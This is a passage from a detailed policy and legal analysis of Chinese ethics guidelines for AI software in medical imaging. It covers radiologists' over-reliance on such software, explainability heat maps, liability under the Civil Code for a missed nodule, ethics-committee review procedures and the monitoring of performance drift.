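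*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* reports a real and more extreme example of the same trade-off. The software screens X-rays for a bowel blockage in children in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. Used alone, it had a sensitivity and a specificity of 81.7% each. Three radiologists who used it had a specificity of 93% but a sensitivity of only 47.6%, so they must have dismissed at least two-fifths of the cases it correctly flagged. Only three radiologists took part, so these figures may not apply to other doctors.

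Hospitals can reduce the loss by having a second doctor review any flag the first wants to dismiss. If this halved the wrong dismissals in the example, detection would rise to about 92.

### Over-reliance and lost skills

Doctors can also trust the software too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced radiologists were misled least, but even they got more than half of these cases wrong. A correct answer meant choosing the right category of suspicion, so a wrong answer was not always a missed cancer.

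Doctors can also be misled when the software flags nothing. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which readers did worse when the software had missed a cancer, and a trial in which incorrect advice misled even doctors trained in AI. In the example above, a doctor reassured by the software might find none of the five cancers it missed, instead of finding two.

Experiments may exaggerate the problem, because wrong advice is much rarer in a hospital. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital group. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, though death rates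 stayed roughly the same.

Some radiologists also rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all, even after years of use. Leaving the final diagnosis to a doctor can therefore mean a careful second opinion or almost none, depending on the doctor.

Doctors who rely on software may become worse at working without it. In a Polish study that Sánchez cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced software. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4%. The drop is worrying, but the study only compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. It is also unclear whether radiologists lose skills in the same way.

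If doctors' diagnostic skills decline as they rely on AI, the rule that a doctor must make the final diagnosis will protect patients less each year, because doctors need those skills to notice the software's errors. To check for a decline, hospitals could have radiologists read some scans before seeing the software's output, then compare their results with those from a few years earlier. Sánchez also recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

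### Is software now as good as a radiologist?

According to the published evidence, software matches radiologists on some narrow tasks but not yet across the whole job. There seems to be no study comparing the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 with radiologists on a broad range of ordinary scans. Most of the evidence concerns specialised products or older models, so it may understate what the newest ones can do.

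*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a review from November, found that software working alone detected 82–92% of fractures on X-rays, with a specificity of 69–89%. In the one study that checked the answers against CT, the radiologist performed better. On chest X-rays, sensitivity was 95% for critical findings in one study but 64% for all abnormalities in another. The review rates the evidence for software alone as low quality.

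Software that writes whole reports probably performs at a level between trainees and fully qualified radiologists. Two radiologists placed such software there in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

Mammography software already scores closer to the maximum. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports an AUC of about 0.92 or 0.93 for several products and raises the possibility that software alone has reached a limit. An upgraded version of one product gave the highest risk score to more of the cancers that radiologists had already found, but not to more of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The reason may be a limit to what a mammogram shows, or it may be that developers train on similar images, in which case a different kind of model might still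 do better.

### Where software already clears scans alone

Some software already gives a result with no doctor involved. The first was IDx-DR, which American regulators authorised in 2018 to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In its main trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. ChestLink received European certification in March 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself, according to AuntMinnie.

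In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't clear.

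Vara's main evidence comes from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists still read the mammograms, so the study didn't test the software without a radiologist. They also chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In a more relevant Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reading mammograms from the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the second, AI software cleared the low-risk mammograms and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second method reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3.

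The recall rate also rose. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it went from 4.8% to 5.5%, but wrongly says that this was within the trial's limit. That is seven more recalls for each extra cancer found, about the same ratio as in ordinary screening, so the trade-off seems reasonable. The extra cancers must have come from mammograms that doctors read with the software's help, since women whose mammograms the software clears are not recalled. The trial is therefore good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence that it is safe to let software clear mammograms.

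Chest X-rays are harder because they can show dozens of diseases. In the table, the figures for the United Kingdom come from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), and those for the other three countries come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

| Country | X-rays | Cleared by the software | Wrongly cleared |
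|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10, or 1 in 13 |
| United Kingdom | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 with an important finding, or 1 in 400 |
| Russia (Moscow) | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290, or 1 in 1,100 |
| India | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011, or 1 in 1,000 |

The last column can mislead when disease is rare. The Indian software missed a third of the 3,033 abnormal X-rays, yet in that column it looks nearly as safe as Moscow's. Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05% of all X-rays, but the rate was five times as high among those the software cleared. The misses harmed nobody because this was a silent trial, in which doctors worked as usual without seeing the software's results.

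Vasilev and colleagues are too confident in concluding that such software is ready for clinical use. In their review, they report a specificity of 100% for the software in the Moscow study, which Vasilev also led, apparently by treating every X-ray the software didn't clear as if it were abnormal. That would mean 45% of a general population had disease, although they put the usual range at 1–20%.

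### Can an explanation help a doctor catch errors?

The Subcommittee wants developers to explain deep-learning models well enough for doctors and regulators to "understand and trust" their output. It defines a black box as a system whose inner structure is unknown, so people can study it only by comparing its inputs with its outputs. Engineers can read all the millions of numbers in a neural network, but those numbers don't explain its output in a way that a doctor can check.

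The most common explanation is a heat map, a coloured layer over the scan that marks the areas that most influenced the result. The simplest method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A popular alternative, Grad-CAM, does this for larger patterns inside the network, which gives a smoother but blurrier map. A third method covers one patch of the scan at a time and records how far the score falls.

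Heat maps show which parts of a scan most influenced the model's answer, but not which features in those parts mattered. A red patch over the heart could mean that the model responded to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker. Other software can show similar past cases, or generate a version of the scan that the model would classify as healthy, so that the doctor can compare the two. It can also report signs that a doctor can check, such as a 9 mm nodule with a spiky edge. A language model can write an explanation, but it may sound convincing and have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

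An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used. One test is to remove the highlighted area and see whether the score falls sharply. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tried another test on models for everyday photographs. They replaced a trained model's numbers with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned. Some explanation methods still produced almost the same heat maps, so those maps can't have been explaining what the model had learned. Simple pixel maps and Grad-CAM passed.

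In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods located disease less accurately than a radiologist, especially when the diseased area was small or had a complex shape. A heat map may match the outline poorly because it is wrong, or because it correctly shows that the model relied on something other than the disease.

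Heat maps helped Zech and colleagues discover that their pneumonia model was using the metal markers on X-rays. A researcher who examines hundreds of maps can notice such a pattern, but a doctor who sees one map for a few seconds probably won't.

The best test with doctors is an American experiment published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Good software raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Deliberately biased software lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, but the difference between those two results could be due to chance. The maps often highlighted irrelevant parts of the body, yet most clinicians did not recognise that the software was biased.

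Busy doctors may not look at the explanation. In the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, each alert included a heat map, but even the most engaged group of radiologists moved the cursor over only 45% of alerts.

"Understand and trust" is a poor goal because an attractive heat map can increase a doctor's trust in a wrong answer. Ethics committees should ask researchers to test whether the software's explanations help doctors catch its errors. In this test, doctors would read a set of scans, including some the software is known to have misread, with and without the explanation, and the researchers would count how many errors the doctors catch. Regulators need different information, such as the training data, error rates by hospital and patient group, and the changes in each new version.

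### Should there be exceptions to the rule?

For most scans, the Subcommittee is right to insist on a doctor. A radiologist can consider whether a shadow on the lung comes from last month's operation, phone the ward for more information, and notice a disease that the software wasn't built to find. Even Chen Kuan, whose company InferVision sells imaging software, told China Daily that AI has limited ability with unusual cases. Doctors' mistakes with software are a reason to train them better and organise their work differently before considering whether to remove them from diagnosis.

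The best case for an exception is letting software clear normal screening scans. According to Vara, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and there are too few radiologists to keep reading each one twice. The task is narrow, and researchers can count the abnormal scans the software misses. Radiologists could then spend more time on difficult scans. Where there is no radiologist, the alternative to software may be a long wait or a reading by someone with little training.

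Vara also addresses the worry that performance will change in a new hospital. Its monitoring system tracks the cancers found and women recalled at each site, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the figures fall outside set limits. This safeguard is sensible but slow for a rare disease. A site that screens 10,000 women a year would expect to find about 60 cancers, and chance alone could make that 45 or 75. A drop of a fifth, to 48, might go unnoticed for more than a year. Hospitals should therefore also have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

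A human could still be accountable if section 3.3, which requires a doctor for each diagnosis, allowed an exception. A named head of radiology could choose the AI's threshold, monitor the results and answer for mistakes without reading every scan. That would satisfy section 4.3, which requires a human to be ultimately responsible. Some patients will want a person to look at their scan, and a screening programme could offer them that choice.

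China doesn't yet have the evidence to justify such an exception, but researchers can collect it without breaking the rule. They could repeat the Spanish trial in several provinces, with doctors still reading every scan and making every diagnosis, and then follow the women for two years to count the cancers among those whose mammograms the software would have cleared.

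## Who is responsible when the software, or a claim about it, is wrong?

Under the guidelines, people are always responsible for imaging software, but the Subcommittee did not divide that responsibility between doctors, hospitals and companies. Under China's Civil Code, a hospital pays compensation if its doctor read a scan carelessly, and the maker pays if the software was defective. There seems to be no published Chinese judgment on software that misread a scan, so it is uncertain how courts will apply these rules. The guidelines' only provision on exaggerated claims is that researchers should avoid them.

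### What section 4.3 leaves open

In section 4.3, the Subcommittee asks for a shared system of responsibility that promotes innovation and keeps patients safe. Humans must remain ultimately responsible for designing, deploying and using the technology. The duties of researchers, hospitals, doctors, companies and regulators should be clear at every stage, so that others can trace and audit the results and hold someone to account.

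The Subcommittee names these five groups without giving any of them a specific duty. A research team can assign duties before a study starts by writing down who records the software version, who trains the doctors, who reports errors to the maker and who may switch the software off. Otherwise the hospital and the maker may each assume that the other is watching for errors.

The wording makes humans responsible for design as well as use, so a company can't treat the doctor as the only responsible person. Some companies come close to doing so. Wang Shirui, who runs the online health company Future Doctor (未来医生), told Yang Yuyun (*AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（下）*, 2026) that final responsibility under current law lies with the treating doctor. JD Health, another online provider, said that a doctor who accepts wrong information from AI is responsible for it. Neither mentioned that the maker is liable for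 defects.

### How Chinese law divides liability

A patient has two main routes to compensation under the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020). The first is a claim for careless treatment. The hospital must pay if it or its staff were at fault (Article 1218), judged against the appropriate level of medical care at the time (Article 1221). The second is a claim for a defective product. The maker must pay for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker was not careless (Article 1202). If the product is a medical device, the patient can claim from either the maker or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from the maker (Article 1223).

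Registered imaging software is a medical device, so both routes are open. The law is less clear if a doctor shows a scan to a general chatbot. In a case outside medicine, described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, a Chinese court classified generative AI as a service and applied the ordinary rules on fault. If other courts agree, a patient harmed by a chatbot's answer would have to prove that the company was careless. But Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) think medical AI is very likely to count as a product, as they write in *Healthcare AI 2025*, a guide from the legal publisher Chambers. The uncertainty matters because many hospitals have no rules that separate medical software from general chatbots, according to Legal Daily's review of press commentary, *厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (2026).

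Zhang and colleagues explain that a court deciding whether software is defective usually checks first whether it meets the relevant standards. If it does, experts look for an obvious improvement to the algorithm that would have prevented the harm. A missing warning can also be a defect. Zhang and colleagues are too optimistic about black-box neural networks when they write that experts can always examine the logic of diagnostic AI. Testing the software on several hundred similar scans would be more useful to a court.

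Sources differ on who has to prove whether the product was defective. According to the Chambers guide, the burden of proof stays with the patient, and patients find it hard to hold developers liable. But under the Supreme People's Court's 2017 interpretation on medical damage cases, the patient must show only that the product was used and caused harm, and a maker or hospital that denies liability must prove there was no defect. That rule would help patients a great deal, but it seems untested for imaging software.

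### A missed nodule

Suppose a man has a chest CT in March 2026. The software flags nothing, and the radiologist signs a report that the lungs are clear. A year later, another scan shows a 20 mm cancer. Doctors look back at the first scan and see a 7 mm nodule in the same place.

| Claim | What the patient must prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Against the hospital for a careless reading (Articles 1218 and 1221) | What the radiologist did, fault, harm, and that the fault caused the harm | The first scan, the signed report and the log of the radiologist's actions |
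| Against the maker for a defect (Articles 1202 and 1223) | Use of the software, harm and the link between them; possibly also the defect | The software version, its output, the manual and tests on similar scans |
| Against the hospital for the maker's defect (Article 1223) | The same as against the maker | The same, plus the purchase contract when the hospital seeks its money back |

The patient has to prove all four points in the first row. *医疗护理损害纠纷证明责任研究* (Yun Dan and Wang Yonghui, 2025) confirms this for medical claims generally. Fault is usually the hardest to prove. The nodule is visible on the first scan, but it is much easier to see once someone knows where the cancer grew. A fair test would be to mix the scan with others and show them to ten radiologists who know nothing about the case. If eight report the nodule, the first radiologist was probably careless. If only two do, most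 competent doctors would have missed it too, and the hospital could also rely on Article 1224, which excludes liability where current medicine makes a diagnosis difficult.

A hospital that misses a nodule can't defend itself by pointing out that the software missed it too. Chambers reports that hospitals using AI have no special protection from liability and must check the AI's results independently. At most, the software's miss is weak evidence that the nodule was hard to see.

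The patient must then show how the year's delay harmed him. If surgery could have cured the cancer in 2026 but can't now, the harm is enormous. If the cancer had already spread by the first scan, an earlier diagnosis might have changed little.

A single miss is poor evidence of a defect, because software misses some cancers even when it works as intended. The claim against the maker would be much stronger if the software missed far more nodules than the maker had stated, or if the maker knew that it often missed nodules beside blood vessels and gave no warning. The patient also has to show that a flag would have made a difference. It probably would have, though radiologists sometimes dismiss correct flags.

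If the radiologist was careless and the software was also defective, the 2017 interpretation allows the patient to claim the full amount from either the hospital or the maker. The two then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. Yang Jinming, Wang Na and colleagues (*人工智能医疗中的法律风险防范*, 2025) recommend the same approach for medical AI, with a specialist committee to decide each side's share. If the damages were 600,000 yuan and the hospital's share was 70%, the patient could collect everything from the hospital, which would then claim 180,000 yuan from the maker. If the maker had gone bankrupt, the patient would still be paid in full, and the hospital would lose the 180,000 yuan.

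The radiologist would probably pay nothing. Under Article 1191, employers pay for harm their staff cause at work and can recover the money only from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Overlooking one small nodule would rarely be gross negligence, though signing reports without opening the scans might be.

### Which records would decide the case?

Five kinds of record could change the result:

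- **Software version and threshold.** If the hospital has updated the software since 2026 and kept no copy or record of the old version, experts can't repeat the analysis.
- **The software's output.** It might show that the software did mark the nodule and the radiologist dismissed it, or that the analysis failed and nobody noticed.
- **The radiologist's actions.** A log can show when the radiologist opened the scan, for how long, and whether the software's result was already on the screen.
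- **The original scan and scanner settings.** If the manual requires thin slices and the hospital supplied thick ones, the hospital is more likely to be at fault than the maker.
- **The maker's warnings and earlier error reports.** Under Article 1207, a patient who suffers serious physical harm can claim punitive damages from a company that knowingly sold a defective product.

Hospitals must keep medical records, including test reports, and give patients copies on request. If a hospital hides, loses or alters them, Article 1222 presumes that it was at fault, so the patient doesn't have to prove fault, which is otherwise the hardest task. The Code doesn't mention software logs, so it is unclear whether losing one would also create this presumption. Hospitals should still keep them. You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told Yicai (*患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, 2026) that courts pay particular attention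 to whether the hospital has complete treatment records. Patients have a harder time getting the maker's internal error reports and would probably need a court order.

Article 1222 also presumes fault when a hospital breaks the rules on diagnosis and treatment. Ignoring the imaging guidelines probably wouldn't trigger this presumption, because they concern research ethics. A patient could still cite them as evidence that a careful hospital would, for example, keep traceable records.

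### Is it fair to blame doctors?

Doctors can reasonably object to answering for software that they can't inspect. Zhang Peng, vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital in Guangzhou, told Yang Yuyun that AI sometimes mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule and doesn't account for a patient's recent surgery. Zhang said it is legally unclear whether to blame an error on the AI, a doctor who didn't check its output or the way the hospital organised the work. Yang Jinming and colleagues write that if doctors had to verify every result, the software would save much less time and could even add to their work.

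American research suggests that people tend to blame the doctor. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes mock trials about a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer and the radiologist had not, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed it, as in the example above, or when they learned how often the AI was wrong. *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026) describes a related experiment on a missed brain bleed, in which participants sided with the patient less often if the hospital used AI-assisted double readings instead of single ones.

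The percentages don't apply in China, where judges decide such cases with the help of expert reports. But a log showing that a doctor dismissed a flag would look bad in any court. Michael Bernstein, who led the American mock-trial research, fears that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. Jia and Zhao warn in *Ethical and Legal Governance of Generative AI in Chinese Healthcare* that some staff may instead accept AI results without question to avoid responsibility.

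The best reply to the objection is that doctors can be careful without understanding the algorithm. Zhang Xiaomei (*诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, 2026) argues that the AI's output is not itself the legal standard of care and that courts should ask whether the doctor used the software prudently and checked its result. On this view, a radiologist who examined the whole scan and had a good reason to reject the software's flag would not be at fault, even if the flag turned out to be right. Doctors still need to know what a sufficient check involves. The newspaper Study Times, quoted in Legal Daily, calls for legal rules that specify the steps doctors must take, the level of care required, and who must prove a defect in the AI.

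Other proposals would shift more of the burden to companies. Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (*人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, 2024) propose making it easier for patients to prove their case and treating more of the businesses involved as producers. Chunhao and Ruixue (*Research on Tort Liability in the Context of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) also want compulsory insurance and compensation funds. According to Chambers, China did not require insurance for medical AI as of 2025.

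A compensation fund would help patients who get nothing under current law. If the software in the example performed as well as its maker promised and most radiologists would have missed the nodule, nobody was at fault and the software was not defective. The man would then get no compensation, even though a better reading would have caught his cancer a year earlier.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the doctor in charge. Chambers reports that software that diagnoses by itself takes longer to approve, so companies often present their tools as assistants. That description also makes it easier to blame the doctor for errors.

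### Conflicts of interest

Under section 4.4, researchers should disclose every interest that could affect their objectivity. The team should also have a system for reviewing conflicts and a plan to keep them out of the study's design, data collection, analysis and later use. The Subcommittee did not list the interests that count, but they would clearly include a salary, shares, a patent or research money from the software's maker. A hospital that supplies scans in return for a share of future sales also has a conflict, even if none of its doctors is paid.

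The main weakness is that the team manages its own conflicts of interest. The Subcommittee also doesn't say whether researchers should disclose them to the ethics committee, the patients or the readers of the published study, so a cautious team would disclose them to all three.

Links between companies and researchers are common because companies own most of the software. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, for instance, lists its first author at both Johns Hopkins University and a Beijing company, Sophmind Technology. Readers have reason to check who supplied the software, chose the scans and analysed the results, although the link is not evidence of bias.

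Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) found 237 papers on AI products sold in Europe, and the makers had funded or co-written about half of them. There seems to be no similar figure for China. The best evidence that funding matters comes from other areas of medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of drugs and devices and found that company-sponsored ones were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Part of the difference may arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

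A ban on company involvement would stop much useful research. It is more practical to have people outside the company hold the test scans and calculate the results, under a plan published in advance. The company should also agree at the start that the team may publish a bad result.

### Exaggerated claims

In section 6, the Subcommittee asks researchers to judge their results objectively, avoid one-sided exaggeration and false publicity, and not mislead the public. The only outright ban on inflating results concerns synthetic data. The Subcommittee addresses section 6 to research staff, so it doesn't clearly cover a company's sales team or a hospital's press office. China's Advertising Law is stricter and prohibits advertisements for a medical device from guaranteeing that the device works or stating a cure rate, but these limits don't apply to an ordinary journal article.

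Overstated conclusions have been common in this field. In 2020, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning with doctors on medical images. In 61 of them, the abstract stated that the AI was at least as good as the doctors. Only nine were prospective, half compared the AI with four or fewer experts, and just 31 mentioned that further prospective research was needed. Software has since improved a great deal, and many of those claims may now be true, but the studies were too weak to support them.

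A claim can also mislead without containing anything false. A press release might correctly report how many overlooked tumours the software found but leave out how many healthy people it flagged. Researchers can prevent this by reporting the number of false alarms in the same sentence as the number of tumours found, and by asking a colleague outside the project to compare the press release with the results.

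Exaggerated claims can harm patients by encouraging doctors to rely too much on the software. They can also be expensive for the maker. If a company advertises a sensitivity of 95% and experts measure 80%, the patient in the earlier example has much better evidence of a defect. Hospitals should therefore write the promised sensitivity and specificity into the purchase contract, along with the scanners and patients those figures apply to. If the software then falls short in a local test, the hospital can demand a correction or a refund before anyone is harmed.

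## What must an ethics committee check, before and after approval?

Before a study starts, an ethics committee should check that the research is lawful and useful, and that the team keeps good records and has permission to use the scans. After approval, it should check at least once a year whether anything has changed, including how well the software works. The later checks are harder because software can begin to miss far more cancers while the number of alarms stays almost the same.

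### What to check before approval

In section 5.3 of the guidelines, the Subcommittee first says that research should follow Chinese law, international ethical norms and professional consensus, and aim to solve a clinical problem, benefit patients or improve public health. A committee can test a study's value by asking what doctors would do differently if they had the software, because even an accurate model has little value if it changes nothing.

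The committee should also check the study's design and sample size. A common formula for the number of patients with the disease is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ d²

Here s is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error on either side. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of three percentage points, the study needs about 203 people with cancer, in line with the earlier figure of 200. For a specificity of 90% with the same margin, it needs about 384 healthy people. A study with 5,000 healthy people and 30 people with cancer would, despite its size, have a margin of error for sensitivity of about eight points.

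The second review point is transparency and traceable responsibility. Committees should check that research records, including those of reliability tests and validation, are complete and clear. The most useful record is a dated list of every model version the team tried on the test data, because it shows whether the published score is the best of many attempts. The Subcommittee also wants evidence that the model works on different equipment. Its request for tests across hospitals and populations is in section 5.2 rather than in this review point, so committees should apply that section too.

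The committee should confirm that the data come from a lawful source and that the "data provider" has given formal authorisation. The provider could be the hospital or the patient, so a careful committee would ask for the hospital's agreement and either the patients' consent or a valid waiver. A company that bought its scans from a dealer should be able to trace the permissions back to the hospital. The application should also state who may see, copy or pass on the scans.

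The last item is an emergency plan for data security. The Subcommittee's wording, read literally, asks the committee to help draw up this plan, but it makes more sense for the team to write it and the committee to assess it. The plan should name the person who will cut off access after a leak, preserve the logs and inform the authorities and patients. The team also needs a rule for when doctors should stop using the software, because a plan for leaks doesn't cover failures such as missed tumours.

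### Sharing scans under the FAIR principles

The Subcommittee wants shared data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) set out these principles in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*. For a collection of chest CTs, they would mean roughly this:

- **Findable:** the collection has a permanent identifier and a catalogue entry that describes the scans, scanners and diseases.
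- **Accessible:** the entry explains how to request the scans and who decides.
- **Interoperable:** the scans and labels use standard formats and standard names for diseases, so that other teams' software can read them.
- **Reusable:** the collection comes with its origin, labelling rules and permitted uses.

Data can be FAIR without being public. A hospital can publish the catalogue entry and still refuse most requests for the scans. The entry can also stay online after the hospital deletes the scans, so other researchers can see what data an older model was trained on.

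A detailed description makes a collection more useful but can help someone identify a patient with a rare disease. The Subcommittee requires sharing to comply strictly with regulations as well as with FAIR, so a hospital should leave out any detail that would identify a patient.

### How the application proceeds

The imaging guidelines don't set out a review procedure, but the 2026 AI review measures do. The measures apply to AI research and development that may create ethical risks, including risks to life and health. Violating them can lead to penalties under other laws, such as the Data Security Law, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) makes the measures sound as optional as the imaging guidelines.

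1. The project leader submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The plan covers funding, how the algorithm works, data sources, test methods, the intended product and its users. The risk assessment includes monitoring and an emergency plan.
2. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If papers are missing, it must list them all at once.
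3. At least five members meet. Those present must include experts in AI technology, its application, ethics and law. Outside advisers may attend but can't vote.
4. The committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it within 30 days, or later in complicated cases. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal.
5. The committee reviews the project again, generally at least every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it.

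Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* compares this continuing supervision to the way China regulates medicines and medical research. It would therefore be familiar to hospitals, but less so to software companies that have never dealt with an ethics committee.

Two committee members can review a low-risk project or a small change to an approved one. They can also carry out follow-up reviews when the project has had no major changes. This saves time but is poorly suited to catching performance drift, since a model can get worse even when nobody has changed it. If either member has doubts, the case goes to a full meeting, so at least one of them should be able to interpret the monitoring results.

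### Does imaging software need a second look by outside experts?

Projects on a national list need expert re-examination after the committee's first review, but most imaging software probably doesn't. One of the list's three entries is the development of "highly autonomous" automated decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. A lung-nodule detector clearly affects health, but it has little autonomy if a doctor reads every scan and makes the diagnosis.

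Neither set of measures that uses the phrase defines it. On 30 November 2026, the science ministry published ethics guidelines for intelligent robots that, according to CCTV News, link high autonomy to continuous learning and self-adapting behaviour. A different subcommittee wrote these guidelines for physical machines, so they are only a rough guide to what the phrase means for imaging software.

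Software that clears normal scans with no doctor involved is the strongest candidate for re-examination. The imaging guidelines rule out using it, but a team could still develop it and test it silently, and the list covers development. A model that keeps retraining itself on new patients might also qualify, even with a doctor in charge. Software that only reorders the queue is borderline, because it acts alone and can delay a patient's diagnosis, though a doctor eventually reads every scan.

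Under the general ethics review measures of September 2023, the committee makes the initial decision on whether a project is on the list of those that need expert re-examination. It should write down its reasons, because a team that carries out a listed project without re-examination can face penalties. For a listed project, provincial authorities or the relevant national department appoint at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. The experts generally have 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds must agree. The team must register the project on a national platform, and follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

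Projects already under regulatory approval, registration or filing are exempt from re-examination if the regulator makes ethical compliance a condition or supervises it. In its official explanation, the industry ministry presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The AI measures mention synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services but not medical devices, though the list ends with a word (等) that can mean "and so on".

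The general measures have a broader exemption, which could cover a product going through device registration with a clinical trial, since the trial needs ethics approval. The argument for exemption is weaker for a product registered without a trial, and weaker still for a university prototype that no regulator has reviewed. Even where the exemption applies, it removes only the outside re-examination. The project would still need its committee's approval and, since it stays on the list, apparently also the six-monthly follow-up.

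### Does one project face two reviews?

A hospital study can usually go through one review if the committee meets both sets of rules. The National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) already require approval for research on people or their data. The two sets overlap heavily but differ on who must take part and how they vote.

| | 2023 medical review measures | 2026 AI review measures |
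|---|---|---|
| Main users | Hospitals, universities and research institutes | The same, plus companies |
| Members | At least seven, including experts in life science, medicine, ethics and law | At least seven, including experts in AI, its application, ethics and law |
| Minimum at a meeting | Not specified | Five |
| Votes needed | More than half of all members | Two-thirds of those present, under the general measures |
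| Decision | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, with extensions |
| Follow-up | At least every 12 months | Generally at least every 12 months, or six for listed projects |

If five members of a 15-person committee meet, four votes are enough for a decision under the AI rules, but the medical rules require eight. A hospital that wants one decision to be valid under both sets of rules should add an AI expert to its medical committee and follow the stricter rule on each point.

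It is less clear whether the medical measures could replace the AI measures altogether. Under Article 35 of the AI measures, a department's special rules on AI ethics review take priority if they fit the spirit of the measures. The medical measures don't mention AI, so they are hard to describe as special rules on AI review. The question matters most for studies of anonymised scans, which the medical measures may exempt from review. The AI measures have no matching exemption, only the faster procedure for low risks, so a study that is exempt under the medical measures may still need review under the AI measures.

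A joint project between a hospital and a company could still face two reviews, because the hospital must review its part before it provides scans and the company may have its own committee. The AI measures let institutions recognise each other's review results. Liu Junrong, the Guangzhou ethicist, told Zhang Fan that institutions shouldn't skip review altogether when they do this, because even hospitals of the same grade differ in skill and risk control. Liu suggests that two members of the second committee check the plan and the consent form online. For imaging software, they should also ask whether anyone has tested it on their hospital's scanners.

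### How software gets worse after approval

A model can perform poorly at a new hospital because the images or patients are different. Its performance can also drift at one hospital as the images or patients change over time. The hospital might replace a CT scanner, for example, or start offering health checks and so see smaller tumours. A new disease can also produce shadows that were absent from the model's training data.

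Updating a model can also introduce new problems. For example, a model retrained to find more small nodules may become worse at finding large ones beside the heart. The Subcommittee therefore asks committees to check for new problems after each new version, as well as for drift.

Hospitals can look for drift in three places:

- **The images.** A program compares this month's scans with earlier ones, for example in brightness, slice thickness and patients' ages. It gives a quick warning but can't show whether diagnoses got worse.
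- **The software's results.** Staff track how many scans the software flags and how confident it is. This is also quick and cheap.
- **Confirmed outcomes.** Staff compare the results with biopsies, later scans and final diagnoses. This measures what matters to patients, but the answers may take months or years.

Running the software on a fixed set of old scans is a good test after an update, because any difference in the results must come from the new version. The test can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, because the set contains no scans from it.

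### Why counting alarms can miss the worst failure

In the earlier screening example, 100 of 10,000 people have cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows what happens if one of these figures falls.

| | At approval | Specificity falls to 85% | Sensitivity falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 5 | 25 |
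| False alarms | 990 | 1,485 | 990 |
| Scans flagged | 1,085 (10.9%) | 1,580 (15.8%) | 1,065 (10.7%) |

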